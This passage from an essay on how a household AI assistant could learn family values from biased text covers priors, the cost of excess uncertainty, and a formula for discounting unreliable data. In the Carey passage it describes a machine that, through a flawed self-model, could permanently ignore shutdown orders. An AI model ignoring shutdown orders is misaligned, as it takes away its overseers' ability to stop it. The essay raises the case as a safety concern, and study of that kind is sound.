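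A biased prior can also pass the test, which checks only whether some values could explain an order, however improbable the prior makes them. Milli and colleagues say they know of no equally simple check for a learner that uses its prior. A designer could run a copy without the prior alongside the assistant, but this would still detect only missing features.

Carey's objection concerns errors in the machine's model of its own actions. In his example, a person always chooses the better of two actions, but the model treats both as the same action. The machine therefore predicts every order and passes the test perfectly, then carries out the worse action every time. If the household assistant's records didn't distinguish a single gift from a monthly one, the family might order ten single gifts, and the assistant would then set up a monthly payment. Carey notes that if the better action is to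 shut down, the machine could permanently ignore shutdown orders, which is part of why he wants a separate shutdown mechanism.

### The cost of too much doubt

Discarding text because it is unreliable could leave a machine too uncertain about what people value. Simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that excess uncertainty makes a machine less useful, especially when it has many options, because a person can stop a bad action but can't make the machine think of a better one.

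Suppose the assistant can propose one gift from a list. The family never sees the rest of the list, but always decides correctly whether to accept the proposed gift. The value of each gift to the family follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $10. If the assistant ignores the text and proposes a gift at random, the family gains $4 on average, however long the list is. If the text ranks the gifts correctly and the assistant proposes the best one, the average gain is $4 with one gift on the list, $6.80 with two, and $15.40 with ten. Ignoring a correct ranking of ten gifts therefore loses the family $11.40 on average.

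As the vaccine surveys suggested, biased data can be more accurate about comparisons than about levels. A designer could therefore trust text less on how much families want to give than on which gifts they prefer.

### Setting the discount without knowing the bias

Reznik derived a formula for the power that gives the best predictions. For a single unknown, such as the share of families who would be glad of the gift, it is

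a = 1 / (2 × N × D + 1)

N is the number of posts. D measures how far the text's distribution of views is from the real one (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), and is zero if they match. The table applies the formula to 10,000 posts when the true share is 46%.

| Error in the text | Most that any amount of text is worth | Best power for 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1 |
| 1 point | 2,500 posts | 0.2 |
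| 5 points | 100 posts | 0.01 |
| 16 points | 10 posts | 0.001 |
| 39 points | 1.5 posts | 0.00015 |

A power of 0.001 is therefore right if the text is off by about 16 points, which is close to the error of the American Facebook survey in May 2021. The last row, which matches the typical error of the Indian survey, is only a rough guide, because the formula is less accurate when the text counts for so little. These figures are for the share of all families. The text counts for less when the question is about one family, because families differ.

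The designer still has to supply D, but according to Reznik, an estimate within an order of magnitude is enough in practice, and using twice the best power does little harm. His formula also shows that too high a power does more harm than too low a one. A learner that uses ten times the best power will give a long series of real answers about 1/28 of the probability it could have, while one that uses a tenth of the best power will give them about half. This is a good reason to choose the lower power when in doubt. For the household assistant, there is a second reason, because Reznik assumes that the real answers keep arriving, and an overconfident assistant stops asking for them.

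Reznik suggests estimating D from how much several older datasets disagree. This works poorly if the datasets share a bias. For example, forums, newspapers and charity websites may all be biased towards praising giving. Misra would use real data to choose the power, increasing it only while this improves predictions of what people actually said or did. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) also uses real data to decide how many simulated answers a researcher should use, and treats that number as the number of people the model can stand in for.

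Any such figure applies only to similar questions. Bradley stresses that selection bias can differ between questions in the same survey, so a model's answers might be as informative as those of hundreds of people on train fares, but only two people on what a family owes a grandmother. A designer would need real people's answers to set a separate discount for each subject.

The assistant could collect some of these answers itself. If families sometimes decide wrongly, the narrow prior centred on +1 implies that about 6 of the first 20 will refuse the gift, whereas about 14 would refuse if the true centre were −1. The designer would have to make the assistant ask, because it would calculate that each question leaves a family $2.31 worse off. Asking all 20 costs them about $46 in total if the prior is right, but saves each family an average of $7.69 if it is wrong. In that case, every later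 family also benefits from the correction.
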